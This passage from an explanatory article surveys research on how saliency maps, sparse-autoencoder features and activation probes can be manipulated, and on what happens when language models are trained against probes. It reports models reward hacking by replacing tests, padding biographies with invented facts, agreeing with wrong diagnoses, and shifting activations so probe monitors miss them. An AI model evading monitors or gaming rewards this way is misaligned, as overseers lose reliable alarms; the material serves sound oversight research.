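The new maps would be accurate if the extra training had also changed what the networks relied on. Heo and colleagues tested this on one altered network by disturbing pixels in the order each map ranked them. Pixels ranked high on the original map mattered about as much to the altered network as to the original, but those ranked high on the new map mattered less than pixels chosen at random. The altered network still relied on the same parts of the picture, so its new map was wrong.

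### Comparing several explanation methods

An auditor might hope to catch a false map by running a second method. How well this works depends on which method the attacker targeted. Heo and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the parts of the input, and with plain gradients. For ResNet50, one of the three networks, these are the shares of maps that falsely highlighted the frame:

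| Method targeted by the attacker | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

If the attacker had targeted Grad-CAM, an auditor who also ran LRP would have seen the two maps disagree. An attack on LRP affected other methods' maps much more. This pattern varied between networks. On DenseNet121, the same attack on Grad-CAM also changed 92.1% of the gradient maps. In the experiments by Anders and colleagues, one altered network produced false maps under three gradient-based methods at once. Agreement between related methods is weak evidence that any of them is right. Disagreement is more informative, but the auditor can't tell from it which map to believe.

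### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to smooth out the kinks. For max(x₁, x₂), this replaces the sharp corner with a gentle bend. With a common smoothing function at a moderate setting, the gradient becomes about (0.5025, 0.4975) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.4975, 0.5025) at (1.00, 1.01). This makes the map more stable but less detailed. It barely changes between these two inputs, but it gives x₁ and x₂ roughly equal credit, even though the original function depends on only one of them at each point.

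In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed only the explanation, without changing the network's answers, and recovered the original maps from altered pictures. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, gave similar results but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation. Attackers who knew about the smoothing could still fool both methods, but with more difficulty. Heo and colleagues could also produce false SmoothGrad maps by altering a network, but only by losing around 10% of its top-5 accuracy (how often the correct answer is among its top five guesses), which an auditor would be more likely to notice.

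Developers can also train flatter networks from the start. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) did this by keeping the weights small, using smooth units and penalising curvature directly. They measured the correlation between the maps before and after adding noise to pictures. Their training raised it from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP, which was already stable. Moderate settings reduced accuracy slightly, while strong ones reduced it a lot. The main tests used random noise, and a deliberate attacker would probably change the maps more.

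Tests against deliberate changes are less encouraging. In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that attackers had already been working with smoothed networks, so smoothing alone can't be enough. They trained networks on extra examples chosen to keep the gradient pointing the same way around each picture. On small pictures of clothing, about 70% of the most important pixels were still ranked among the most important after the strongest attack they tried, compared with 48% for smoothing alone. Accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 88.4% for a version trained to resist only weak attacks.

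*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes a training method that widens the gaps between the scores of different inputs and does not use curvature. With wider gaps, a small disturbance is less likely to change the inputs' ranking. This makes sense if people mostly look at which inputs rank highest.

More recently, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. For each picture, they computed attribution maps for 100 noisy copies and sorted the pixels in each map into important and unimportant. They certified a pixel only if they could be confident that it would fall in the same group in more than 75% of all such noisy copies, and left it blank otherwise. This guarantees that no change to the picture below a certain size can move a certified pixel to the other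 group.

The drawback is that the map has only two levels and many gaps. Plain gradient maps of the input had almost no certified pixels. The guarantee also covers only small changes. In the main tests, it covered changes up to a total size of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between two pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, and the change is spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can move by only about a fifteenth of one brightness step. Changing every value by 8 steps, the size of the random changes in the 2017 study, gives a total of about 12, more than a hundred times the guaranteed limit. The guarantee can be extended to larger changes, but for most methods this leaves more of the map blank.

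Anani and colleagues also found that a stable map can be useless. In one test, they arranged four pictures in a grid and checked whether the map for an object fell on the right picture. Gradient maps from the last layer of one network were among the most stable because they showed nearly the same grid pattern every time, but they located the object no better than chance.

A certificate for a map also doesn't check whether the network has been altered, so if a vendor has altered it, the auditor will receive a certified false map. The defence proposed by Anders and colleagues addresses this by removing from the gradient every component that leads off the surface of realistic data, since an attacker can choose those components freely. In the bank example, this changes the altered weights to about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, which makes the discrimination visible again.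 The method requires an estimate of the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small pictures. Anders and colleagues say that doing this for large photographs is challenging and requires a lot of computation.

The same defence, applied to the two thermometers, turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5). This prevents anyone from passing off f as g, but it also hides which thermometer the model uses. Behaviour on realistic data can determine only the part of the explanation that this method keeps, but an engineer who wants to know what will happen when a thermometer breaks needs the part it removes.

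### Sparse autoencoder features

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and the tools companies now use on language models work differently. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a comparable test on SAE features in the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. They changed or added a single word or word fragment in a short text and compared the most active features before and after.

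Depending on the goal, one such change could leave only 20% to 30% of the original features on the list, or nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. The researchers could also switch individual features on or off. This worked for over 60% of the features they selected, and for about 90% when they tried to switch a feature off. It consistently failed only for features that were least active to begin with, many of which may never activate on any text.

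The changes hardly affected linear probes on the same models. Li and colleagues trained probes to recognise the general character of a text, such as whether a request was harmful or whether a news headline was about business. The share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 for harmful requests. The activations evidently still contained the information, so much of the instability came from the SAE.

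The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the researchers chose the changes to disturb SAE features, not the probes. Changing one word in a text of 10 to 20 words and fragments can also change its meaning, in which case the features should change. A milder test, in which a language model replaced one word with a synonym, partly addresses this second problem. The list of active features still lost about 30% of its members, but none of the individually selected features switched on or off. A label on one strong feature may therefore be more reliable than a summary of all the active features.

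Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring unless someone finds a way to filter out the noise, but they don't regard their results as a verdict against SAEs. The readable features were less dependable than the plain probe, as they were in Google DeepMind's comparison of detectors.

### What an alarm inherits

Suppose a regulator builds an alarm that uses the bank's explanations to flag any decision in which gender makes up more than 20% of the total, counting all contributions as positive. Under the original model, gender makes up 0.9 out of 1.0, or 90%, for the woman in the example, and the alarm goes off. The altered model makes the same decision about her, but gender now makes up 0.9 out of 801, or about 0.1%, and the alarm does not go off.

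The alarm has failed because its only input is the explanation. An alarm that compared the scores of men and women with equal incomes would still work, since the alteration doesn't affect any score. Manipulation can also cause false alarms. Dombrowski and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that a user could alter an input to make a decision look as if it rested on forbidden grounds. If the alarm uses the resulting explanation, one altered application could cause it to flag an honest lender.

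A person who reads the altered explanation is no better placed to notice the change, because the label is right, the accuracy is normal and the chart looks like any other. Whether anything seems odd depends on what the reader expects. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, analyse attacks by what a person can compare with their own judgement, namely the input, the answer and the explanation. The frame of a photograph is an obviously strange reason to call something an elephant. But people expect a bank to consider income and taxes, so the false explanation in the lending example would look more reassuring than the true one. Vadillo and colleagues add that an explanation can make new deceptions possible, such as persuading an expert that a wrong classification is correct.

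### Who has the access

Most of these attacks require more access than an ordinary user has. Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues chose their changes to an image using the network's gradients, and computing those normally requires a copy of the network's weights. Heo, Anders and their colleagues retrained the network. A person who types requests into a commercial chatbot can do neither, and a company that uses explanations only to debug its own models has little reason to manipulate them.

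This only partly protects users' inputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. Li and colleagues also found that texts altered to shift one language model's features shifted those of other models, though less strongly. Changing an input with random noise or synonyms requires no access to the model.

Developers and vendors already have full access to the model, and they may also have a motive to change its explanations. Heo and colleagues describe a developer who discovers that an income-prediction system is biased and, instead of fixing it, alters the model so that the explanation hides the bias. Regulators can check the model's accuracy on their own data, but they have no original model for comparison. The researchers demonstrated this on a standard income dataset. According to LRP, their first classifier relied heavily on race and sex. The altered classifier had essentially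 the same accuracy, but its explanation disguised the bias.

A vendor who supplies the explanations could send the regulator a false chart without altering the model. Altering the model is worthwhile when the regulator runs the explanation tool independently, which would otherwise seem a sensible precaution.

Auditors do better when they can test the model's behaviour directly. At the bank, they can change only an applicant's gender and see the score move by 1.8. The changed applicant is still realistic, and the bank can't hide how it treats realistic applicants without changing that treatment. With the thermometers, they would have to enter two different readings, which never occurs in the data. This would distinguish f from g, but a dishonest vendor could also decide in advance how the model responds to unrealistic inputs. The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues cites earlier work in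 which a biased classifier was made to look completely innocuous to an explanation method that sees only inputs and outputs.

Explanations can also vary without any dishonesty. According to *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026), explanations can depend on the metric a developer picks to measure the distance between data points, even when the resulting classifiers perform about equally well. Those classifiers could still disagree about individual cases, so they match less closely than f and g do. The paper recommends that developers report which metric they used. A developer who tries several metrics and keeps the one whose explanation looks most sensible is applying training pressure, perhaps without realising it.

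## What happens when a model is trained against a probe

Developers apply training pressure most directly when they put a tool's reading into the training objective. One reason to do this is that ordinary training rewards answers that look good, which a model can learn to produce without becoming more honest. Wehner and Fritz (2025) point out in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* that a model's text seldom shows whether it is answering truthfully, while probes have detected dishonesty with high accuracy. Training on a probe might therefore reward honesty where training on the text can't.

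A model trained against a probe may learn to circumvent it, so that only the probe's reading improves, and some researchers want developers to rule out such training altogether. A similar problem has appeared in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising flagged reasoning can make the reasoning look clean while the misbehaviour continues. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on outputs alone can also make reasoning look clean.

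### The training cycle

A September 2026 study from Zurich and Tübingen, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), tested whether a probe could make a model safer with no other signal to train on. For harmfulness, the researchers started from two models that comply with harmful requests, so that any improvement would come from the probe. One was Llama 3 8B, whose refusals they had removed. The other was Mistral 7B, which had no training in refusal to begin with. For honesty they used Qwen3-14B, which can reason before it answers. (The names give the models' sizes: 8B means eight billion weights.)

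To fit the first harmfulness probe, they ran the model over 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels, and recorded its activations at one layer. They gave each token (a word or part of a word) the label of the answer it came from.

They then repeated the following cycle up to 50 times. The model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probe scored every token in its answers. The researchers adjusted the model to lower the scores, then either left the probe unchanged or updated it.

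To update the probe, they ran the changed model over the same 1,500 labelled answers and continued fitting the probe on the new activations, so that it adjusted to how the model now represented the texts. In a third version of the experiment, they discarded the probe after every cycle and fitted a new one from scratch.

They also varied the kind of probe, mainly comparing one linear probe with a set of 16 probes that work on non-linear combinations of the activation's numbers. The set flags a token if any probe in it does.

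### What the training minimises

Each update lowers a loss with two parts:

L = L_probe + β · L_KL

L_probe = (1/|T|) · Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ))

T is the collection of tokens in the new answers, and |T| is the number of tokens. hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ(hₜ) is probe k's score for that activation. A score above 0 means "harmful". The sum over k has one term for the single probe and 16 for the set of probes.

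The expression max(0, 1 + z) is called a hinge loss. The toy probe in the first section gave a request about explosives a score of 1.5, which would give a loss of 2.5 here. A score of −0.5 is on the safe side of the boundary but still gives a loss of 0.5, because the hinge loss includes a margin of 1. At −1 or below, the loss is 0 and no longer drives the score down.

L_KL keeps the model close to its original self on ordinary requests. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the old ones. Suppose the original model gave two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 50% each. The divergence is then

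0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37,

while identical probabilities would give 0. The number β sets how much this counts. The researchers used 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models, so a shift of that size would add about 1.5 or 5.9 to the loss. They computed this part only on harmless conversations, which leaves the model free to change its answers to harmful requests.

However, the formula does not measure the model's behaviour. In the toy example, the model's later layers did not use the first number in the activation. Lowering that number from 2 to 0.3 would bring the score to −1.05 and the probe loss to 0, but the model would still explain explosives exactly as before.

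### Frozen and updated probes

Something very similar happened with frozen probes. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT for both models and every kind of probe. StrongREJECT uses a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much usable help an answer gives to a harmful request.

Updated probes did reduce harmfulness. The researchers picked one version of the model from each training run, namely the least harmful on 100 test prompts among those that kept at least 95% of the original's ability in general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They then tested it on 40 other harmful prompts, with these StrongREJECT scores:

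| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | New probe each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, set of 16 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, set of 16 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Llama with its refusals intact scored 0.09. The gap between frozen probes and the rest is large and appears in every row. Smaller differences are less reliable, since the two continuously updated Llama versions scored 0.22 and 0.05 here but 0.35 and 0.13 on the same 40 prompts at the start of a later experiment.

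A model can lower its probe loss by writing harmless text, or by writing harmful text and representing it differently. The second way worked against the frozen probes because the activations for harmful and harmless text shifted together across a fixed boundary. Refitting the probe mostly prevents this. The activations for the labelled harmful answers shift too, so the new boundary follows them and the penalty returns. Writing harmless text is then the more reliable way to keep the loss low.

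Freezing the probe therefore ruins it as both an alarm and an explanation. It no longer flags harmful answers, and it would lead a reviewer to think that the model represented its own bomb-making instructions as harmless, when the activations had only moved relative to the probe's old boundary.

The continuously updated versions also resisted two standard jailbreak attacks, scoring at most 0.14. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did less well on direct requests with a similar amount of data, scoring 0.15 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama. But it did better than the probes on Llama under one of the attacks. The researchers caution that neither attack was adapted to this kind of training, so the results don't establish that the models are secure.

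### Honesty under pressure

For honesty, the researchers fitted probes on activations from 16 layers, using examples in which a model was instructed to deceive. They tested the result with MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say otherwise. The score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't contradict its stated belief.

Qwen3-14B initially scored 0.47 on MASK, which measures honesty rather than accuracy. Training raised the score to 0.63 against a continuously updated linear probe, 0.70 against the set of 16 non-linear probes, and 0.75 against a set of linear probes, without loss of general ability. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed documents, while the trained model objected that the fossils are real. The trained model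 still gave 2000 as the discovery year of a famous skeleton found in 1988, but sincere mistakes like this don't lower its MASK score.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its MASK score and reported that score on the same 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, chance alone moves a score near 0.5 by about 5 points. If those errors were independent across versions, the best of 30 equally honest versions would look about 10 points better than it was. The true inflation is likely smaller, because successive versions answer the same questions and so their errors are not independent. A rise of 16 points is still less impressive than it looks, but selection can't easily explain a rise of 28. All the honesty figures come from continuously updated probes, so they don't show whether a frozen probe would have failed here too.

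### Harmless answers without refusals

When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the probe-trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally flavourful dish, and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many of its answers to harmful requests took this form. The chosen versions trained with continuously updated probes refused outright in at most 1% of their answers.

The rest were a mixture. Some answers steered towards something safe, such as legal ways to reduce one's taxes in reply to a question about evading them. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, for instance a program whose essential part was missing. A large share, especially from Mistral, was broken text: repeated phrases, or a numbered list with no items in it. StrongREJECT gives all of these a low score, so 0.01 for Mistral means that the model was harmless and says little about whether it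 behaved sensibly. (Harmless requests fared better. The trained models refused at most 6% of a set of safe prompts that only sound dangerous.)

The loss explains part of this. It penalises activations that look harmful but includes no examples of good answers, so it doesn't favour a refusal over a recipe. The way models represent harm may explain more. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model interpreted the request as harmful. Training against a harmfulness probe might push the model the opposite way along the harmfulness direction, so that it treats harmful instructions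 as harmless, though nobody has shown that this happened with the fajitas.

When the researchers ran a freshly fitted probe over a cooking answer of this kind, the highest scores fell on the word "bomb". This is some evidence that the model kept the dangerous meaning while writing about dinner. Anyone who read only the answer would naturally conclude that the model had misunderstood the request, and they could be wrong.

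Whether these answers count as good behaviour depends on what a developer wants. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML conference, describes the same pattern in nearly the same experiment, and its title presents the outcome as a kind of refusal. But a user who receives a fake program believes the model has complied, and the September study's instructions for sorting answers label this category deceptive. A harmfulness probe gives such an answer the best possible score, so training against one bad property can reward another that the probe doesn't measure.

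### What a fresh probe can still detect

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested them on 250 held-out examples of each class. For harmfulness, AUROC was 0.88 on Mistral and 0.89 on Llama before training, 0.87 and 0.90 after training against one continuously updated probe, and 0.85 and 0.87 after training against the set of 16. For honesty, it was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 after. A team that trains against probes can therefore still build an effective new one afterwards, at least in these models.

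Fresh probes did just as well after the frozen runs, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90. They therefore worked equally well on the models that stayed harmful and those that became much safer. A good AUROC from a fresh probe shows that the information is still in the activations, but not whether the training worked.

The test doesn't establish that monitoring still works in general, because the probes were detecting harm in text the model had read from the labelled dataset, not in answers it had written after training. A company would also need to set a new threshold for a newly trained probe before relying on it as an alarm.

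### Letting the probe choose the examples

Frozen probes don't always fail, and an earlier experiment by Wehner and Fritz suggests why. They tried to make Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, reply to online comments less toxically. In one version, they trained it on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. This training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the probe, and still raised it to 35% with the probe.

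In the other version, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The probe scored each reply's toxicity from the model's activations, and DPO trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring reply to the highest-scoring one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. The probe still worked on the trained model, with an AUROC of 0.977.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. A simpler explanation is that the probe was used only before training, to choose the replies based on the original model's activations. Training therefore did not reward the model for representing toxicity differently. In the first version, the probe read the changing model's activations at every step, and the loss rewarded any shift that lowered the probe's toxicity estimate.

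Training on replies chosen by a text classifier instead of the probe cut toxicity slightly further, to 11% rather than 14%. Surprisingly, new probes performed worse on the resulting model, with an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.926 after training on the probe's choices. The researchers ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the toxicity difference is three replies, and the AUROC difference may also be partly due to chance.

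### Penalties and filters in reinforcement learning

Both studies so far trained models using the probe's internal arithmetic or a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models at tasks such as programming, works by trial and error. The model produces many answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds that scored well. The model never has access to the probe's weights, so it might have more trouble evading the probe.

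In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this with Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the task. In their main setting, the model wrote programs, and a flaw let it replace the tests with easier ones of its own. They trained a probe on examples of deception from other settings and subtracted a penalty from the model's reward whenever the probe flagged an answer. They repeated each experiment ten times.

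Most runs still ended in cheating. The model first cheated in ways the probe had always missed. Later, its activations also changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. The probe's score alone was therefore enough to produce the kind of shift that the frozen probes had allowed in the September study.

The arithmetic of the reward shows why small weaknesses matter. A program that passed the tests earned 3, code that ran at all earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns on average

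3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and draws a false flag 10% of the time, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

and honesty pays better. But if the model finds a form of cheating that the monitor catches only half the time, cheating earns 2.0. To see how much this mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, which left no weak spot to find. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. A probe's score on a test set is thus a poor guide to how it will hold up as a training signal.

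### Which uses of the signal worked

The researchers compared three ways of using a monitor. The first subtracted a fixed penalty when the monitor's score crossed a threshold. The second subtracted an amount proportional to the score. The third, called screening, dropped flagged answers from training.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better. Across the runs, the correlation between the share of the reward that came from the monitor and the rate of failed runs was −0.65. Weak or rare penalties had no effect. Stronger penalties also went with larger shifts in the activations, but this correlation was weaker, at 0.24. With a proportional penalty at twice the reward for a correct program, the model stopped trying to solve the problems in 40% of the runs and returned trivial programs or empty text, which the probe didn't flag.

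Screening with a probe did not shift the activations. It also did not stop the model from cheating in ways that the probe already missed, and screening with a language model as the monitor brought no benefit. Even when the researchers used the true labels to drop every cheating answer, cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they didn't count as cheating and stayed in training. The habit of replacing the tests spread through these answers without being penalised.

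A probe trained on cheating from three earlier runs of the same task suppressed cheating much better than the original probe. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the new probe in place, its readings also stayed accurate. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems, cheating was again suppressed, but the activations shifted about as much as with the original probe. The probe had become less reliable even though the training had worked, and a developer who saw only the good behaviour would have no reason to stop trusting it as an alarm.

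Before these comparisons, Wong and colleagues tried probes that average the activations over the whole answer and probes that read only its last token. Both were very sensitive to length, and the model got past them easily as its answers grew longer during training. Averaging dilutes the suspicious tokens, as it did in the Gemini study when a harmful request sat inside a long input. Scores from probes that judged each token separately didn't combine well over long answers either. The researchers settled on a design from the Gemini study that learns which tokens to give weight to.

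### A good training threshold can be a bad alarm threshold

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons together on two other tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more cheating, used easier problems, and replaced penalties with screening when the monitor was a probe. Easier problems help even without a monitor, because honest attempts succeed more often. On the programming task, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating with the easiest set of problems, compared with all runs with the hardest.

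In the first task, the model answered patients' questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggested. The original probe penalty made no difference. The improved version cut the rate of such answers by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the flawed reward, and reduced medical accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The probe behind this result was poor by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.65. At the chosen threshold, it caught 75% of the bad answers in a test set and wrongly flagged 48% of the good ones. A false flag does little harm in training, because the developer loses only one of many practice answers. But if the same probe monitored a million harmless transcripts at the same threshold, it would raise about 480,000 false flags. A company that uses one probe for both training and monitoring therefore needs at least two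 thresholds, and success in one use is only weak evidence of success in the other.

Results were worse on the second task, writing short biographies, where the model learned to pad its answers with invented facts. The improved probe reduced this by only 9 points, while an improved language-model judge reduced it by 86.2 points. The probe had caught 68% of the fabrications in its training dataset but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned.

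### How far the results reach

All of these models are small, with one billion to 14 billion weights, and Wong and colleagues note that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training. The September study also applied fairly little pressure, using 800 answers (50 cycles of 16) compared with 102,400 (400 steps of 256) in the reinforcement-learning study. The reinforcement-learning study kept its probes fixed, so neither study shows whether an updated probe would survive long training by trial and error. The September researchers leave open how their method would fare under stronger optimisation.

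The safety gained from the probes was also easy to lose. When the researchers trained the safer Llama versions further on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the best one rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The score of Llama with its ordinary safety training barely changed, at 0.12. The researchers suspect that the further training overrode a small adjustment to a model that was still harmful underneath, but they haven't tested this. Developers often train a model in several stages, so a probe used in an early stage might have little effect on the finished model.

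A good result for one probe may not extend to the other tools a company relies on. In *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B against one monitor at a time and checked several others. Training against a language-model monitor sometimes weakened a deception probe, and vice versa. The effects varied a great deal between runs. The researchers tested only one model on one programming task, and they call the results preliminary.

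Few properties have been tested this way, and most of them are ones that people can recognise in text. Every refit in the September study used the same labelled answers, so the probe could track only the kinds of harm those labels identified. Training would not have penalised a form of harm that BeaverTails leaves out or labels as safe. Honesty is a harder case, because the examples of deception came from models instructed to deceive. The probe might miss uninstructed deception if a model represented it differently, and refitting on the same examples would not help.

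## Where a concept goes under training and which probes still find it

When a probe stops working on a trained model, the information it detected may have moved, changed form or disappeared. Refitting the probe can repair the alarm only if the information is still in the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tracked concepts through training in image classifiers and language models to find out what happened to them.

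The researchers work at Goodfire, whose business would be hurt by evidence that using interpretability in training ruins monitoring. Goodfire's *intentional design* argues that interpretability can help align a model's training, and the company announced this programme along with a $150 million funding round, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. This commercial interest is a reason to check the study's conclusions closely, although the study also documents several failures in detail.

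Some experiments train a model to produce less of something, such as harmful text. Others let the model represent a concept but penalise it for basing its answer on that concept. For example, a model that screens job applications could still represent an applicant's gender, as long as the score it gave the applicant didn't depend on gender.

### Five levels of monitoring

A company that says it can still monitor a concept might mean that its old alarm works, or only that somebody could build a new one. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels, according to how much of the original linear probe they allow to change:

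| Level | Monitor | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The probe no longer suits the model. The concept may still be easy to read. |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | No weighted sum that the researchers could fit to this layer's numbers separates the cases. |
| 3 | A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer may have lost the concept, or the probe may be too simple, or have too few examples, to find it. |
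| 4 | A probe at a different layer | The concept is unreadable at the other layers tested too. |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The other model can't recognise the concept there. What the trained model represents remains unknown. |

Only testing the original probe shows whether the alarm a company already runs still works. A different model might recognise a harmful request from its wording, but that would not show what the trained model represents.

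The five levels leave out the position in the text where a probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and looked for information about a text's authorship. Results from probes on the words of the text itself changed little. At the last position, where the model is about to answer, probes fitted separately to each version still found the information, but in four of six model families they found it less well after post-training for at least one set of texts. A refitted probe can therefore get somewhat worse even if no one trained against it, so a fair test of training against a probe needs a comparison model that had similar training without the probe.

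### Drift

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Before training, it is (1, 0) when a concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, and the probe reads only the first number. After training, the activation is (0, 1) when the concept is present and (0, −1) when it is absent. The concept has drifted from one direction to another, so the original probe now gives every case a score of 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. A refitted probe that reads the second number has an AUROC of 1.

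Fel and colleagues used a small linear network to work out why this happens. The network makes predictions from several features, one of which the researchers don't want it to use. They block the direction that carries the unwanted feature, and its contribution vanishes from the predictions. The network's errors now rise and fall with the missing feature, and ordinary training reduces the errors by letting it back in along a direction that is still open. The first training step restores

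η · ‖Pw‖² · β

of the feature's influence. Here β is the weight that the best possible prediction gives the feature, η is the size of the training step, and ‖Pw‖² measures how strongly the final layer reads the open directions. If β is 2, ‖Pw‖² is 1 and η is 0.01, the first step restores 0.02, or 1% of what the block removed. Even a perfect block starts to fail immediately. The researchers avoid the word "obfuscation" for this, because it suggests an intention to conceal when training has merely reduced the loss.

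They saw the same thing in a real image model, DINOv2. Their training pictures showed every land bird in front of land and every water bird in front of water, so the model could succeed using only the background. They penalised it for relying on the direction that represented the background, then tested it on all combinations of bird and background. When the penalty stayed on the original direction, accuracy on the hardest combination rose, but the background drifted to another direction. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, the penalty followed the drift, and accuracy on the hardest combination went from about 85% to 95%. When they recomputed it only every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back between updates.

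Drift also affects experiments that remove a concept's direction to test whether a model needs the concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends fitting a new probe to the remaining activations before interpreting the result. Without this one extra fit, researchers could mistake a concept that is still readable elsewhere for one that is gone.

### Erasure

If training moves both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 0), nothing about the concept is left at that layer. Every probe there gives all cases the same score, so retraining a probe on new labels doesn't help.

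One penalty in the bird experiments had this effect because it multiplies the model's sensitivity to the background by the amount of background in the activation, then squares the result. If the output changes by 2 for each unit of background and the activation contains 3 units, the penalty is (2 × 3)² = 36. Training can bring this to 0 by making the model ignore the background or by removing the background from the activation. In DINOv2, training removed much of the background information from the activation, but not all of it. The original probe fell to near chance, and refitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.84. In another image model, ResNet-50, a linear probe could still detect the background under the same penalty.

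Fel and colleagues found that they could prevent the erasure by stopping gradients from flowing through the second factor, the amount of background, so that training could reduce only the sensitivity. Preventing erasure would matter more for harmfulness than for ponds and trees, because a language model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, while a classifier loses nothing useful when it stops representing the background.

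### Nonlinear encoding

A concept can also remain at a layer in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. A linear probe with weights 2 and 1 gives the two present cases scores of 3 and −3, and the two absent cases 1 and −1. The score of 3 is higher than both absent scores and −3 is lower than both, so AUROC is 0.5. Any other weights give the same AUROC, because the present cases always score s and −s and the absent cases d and −d, plus the same offset. Multiplying the two activation values, however, separates the cases perfectly, since the product is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

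The model's next layer can use this information too. Neural networks commonly contain units that compute max(0, x), and four of these are enough to calculate

|a + b| − |a − b|,

where a and b are the two numbers. The result is 2 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent, so a linear probe placed after that layer would work again.

Fel and colleagues saw something similar in DINOv2 when they applied LEACE, an existing method that removes linear information about a concept from a layer. At the ninth layer, the original background probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

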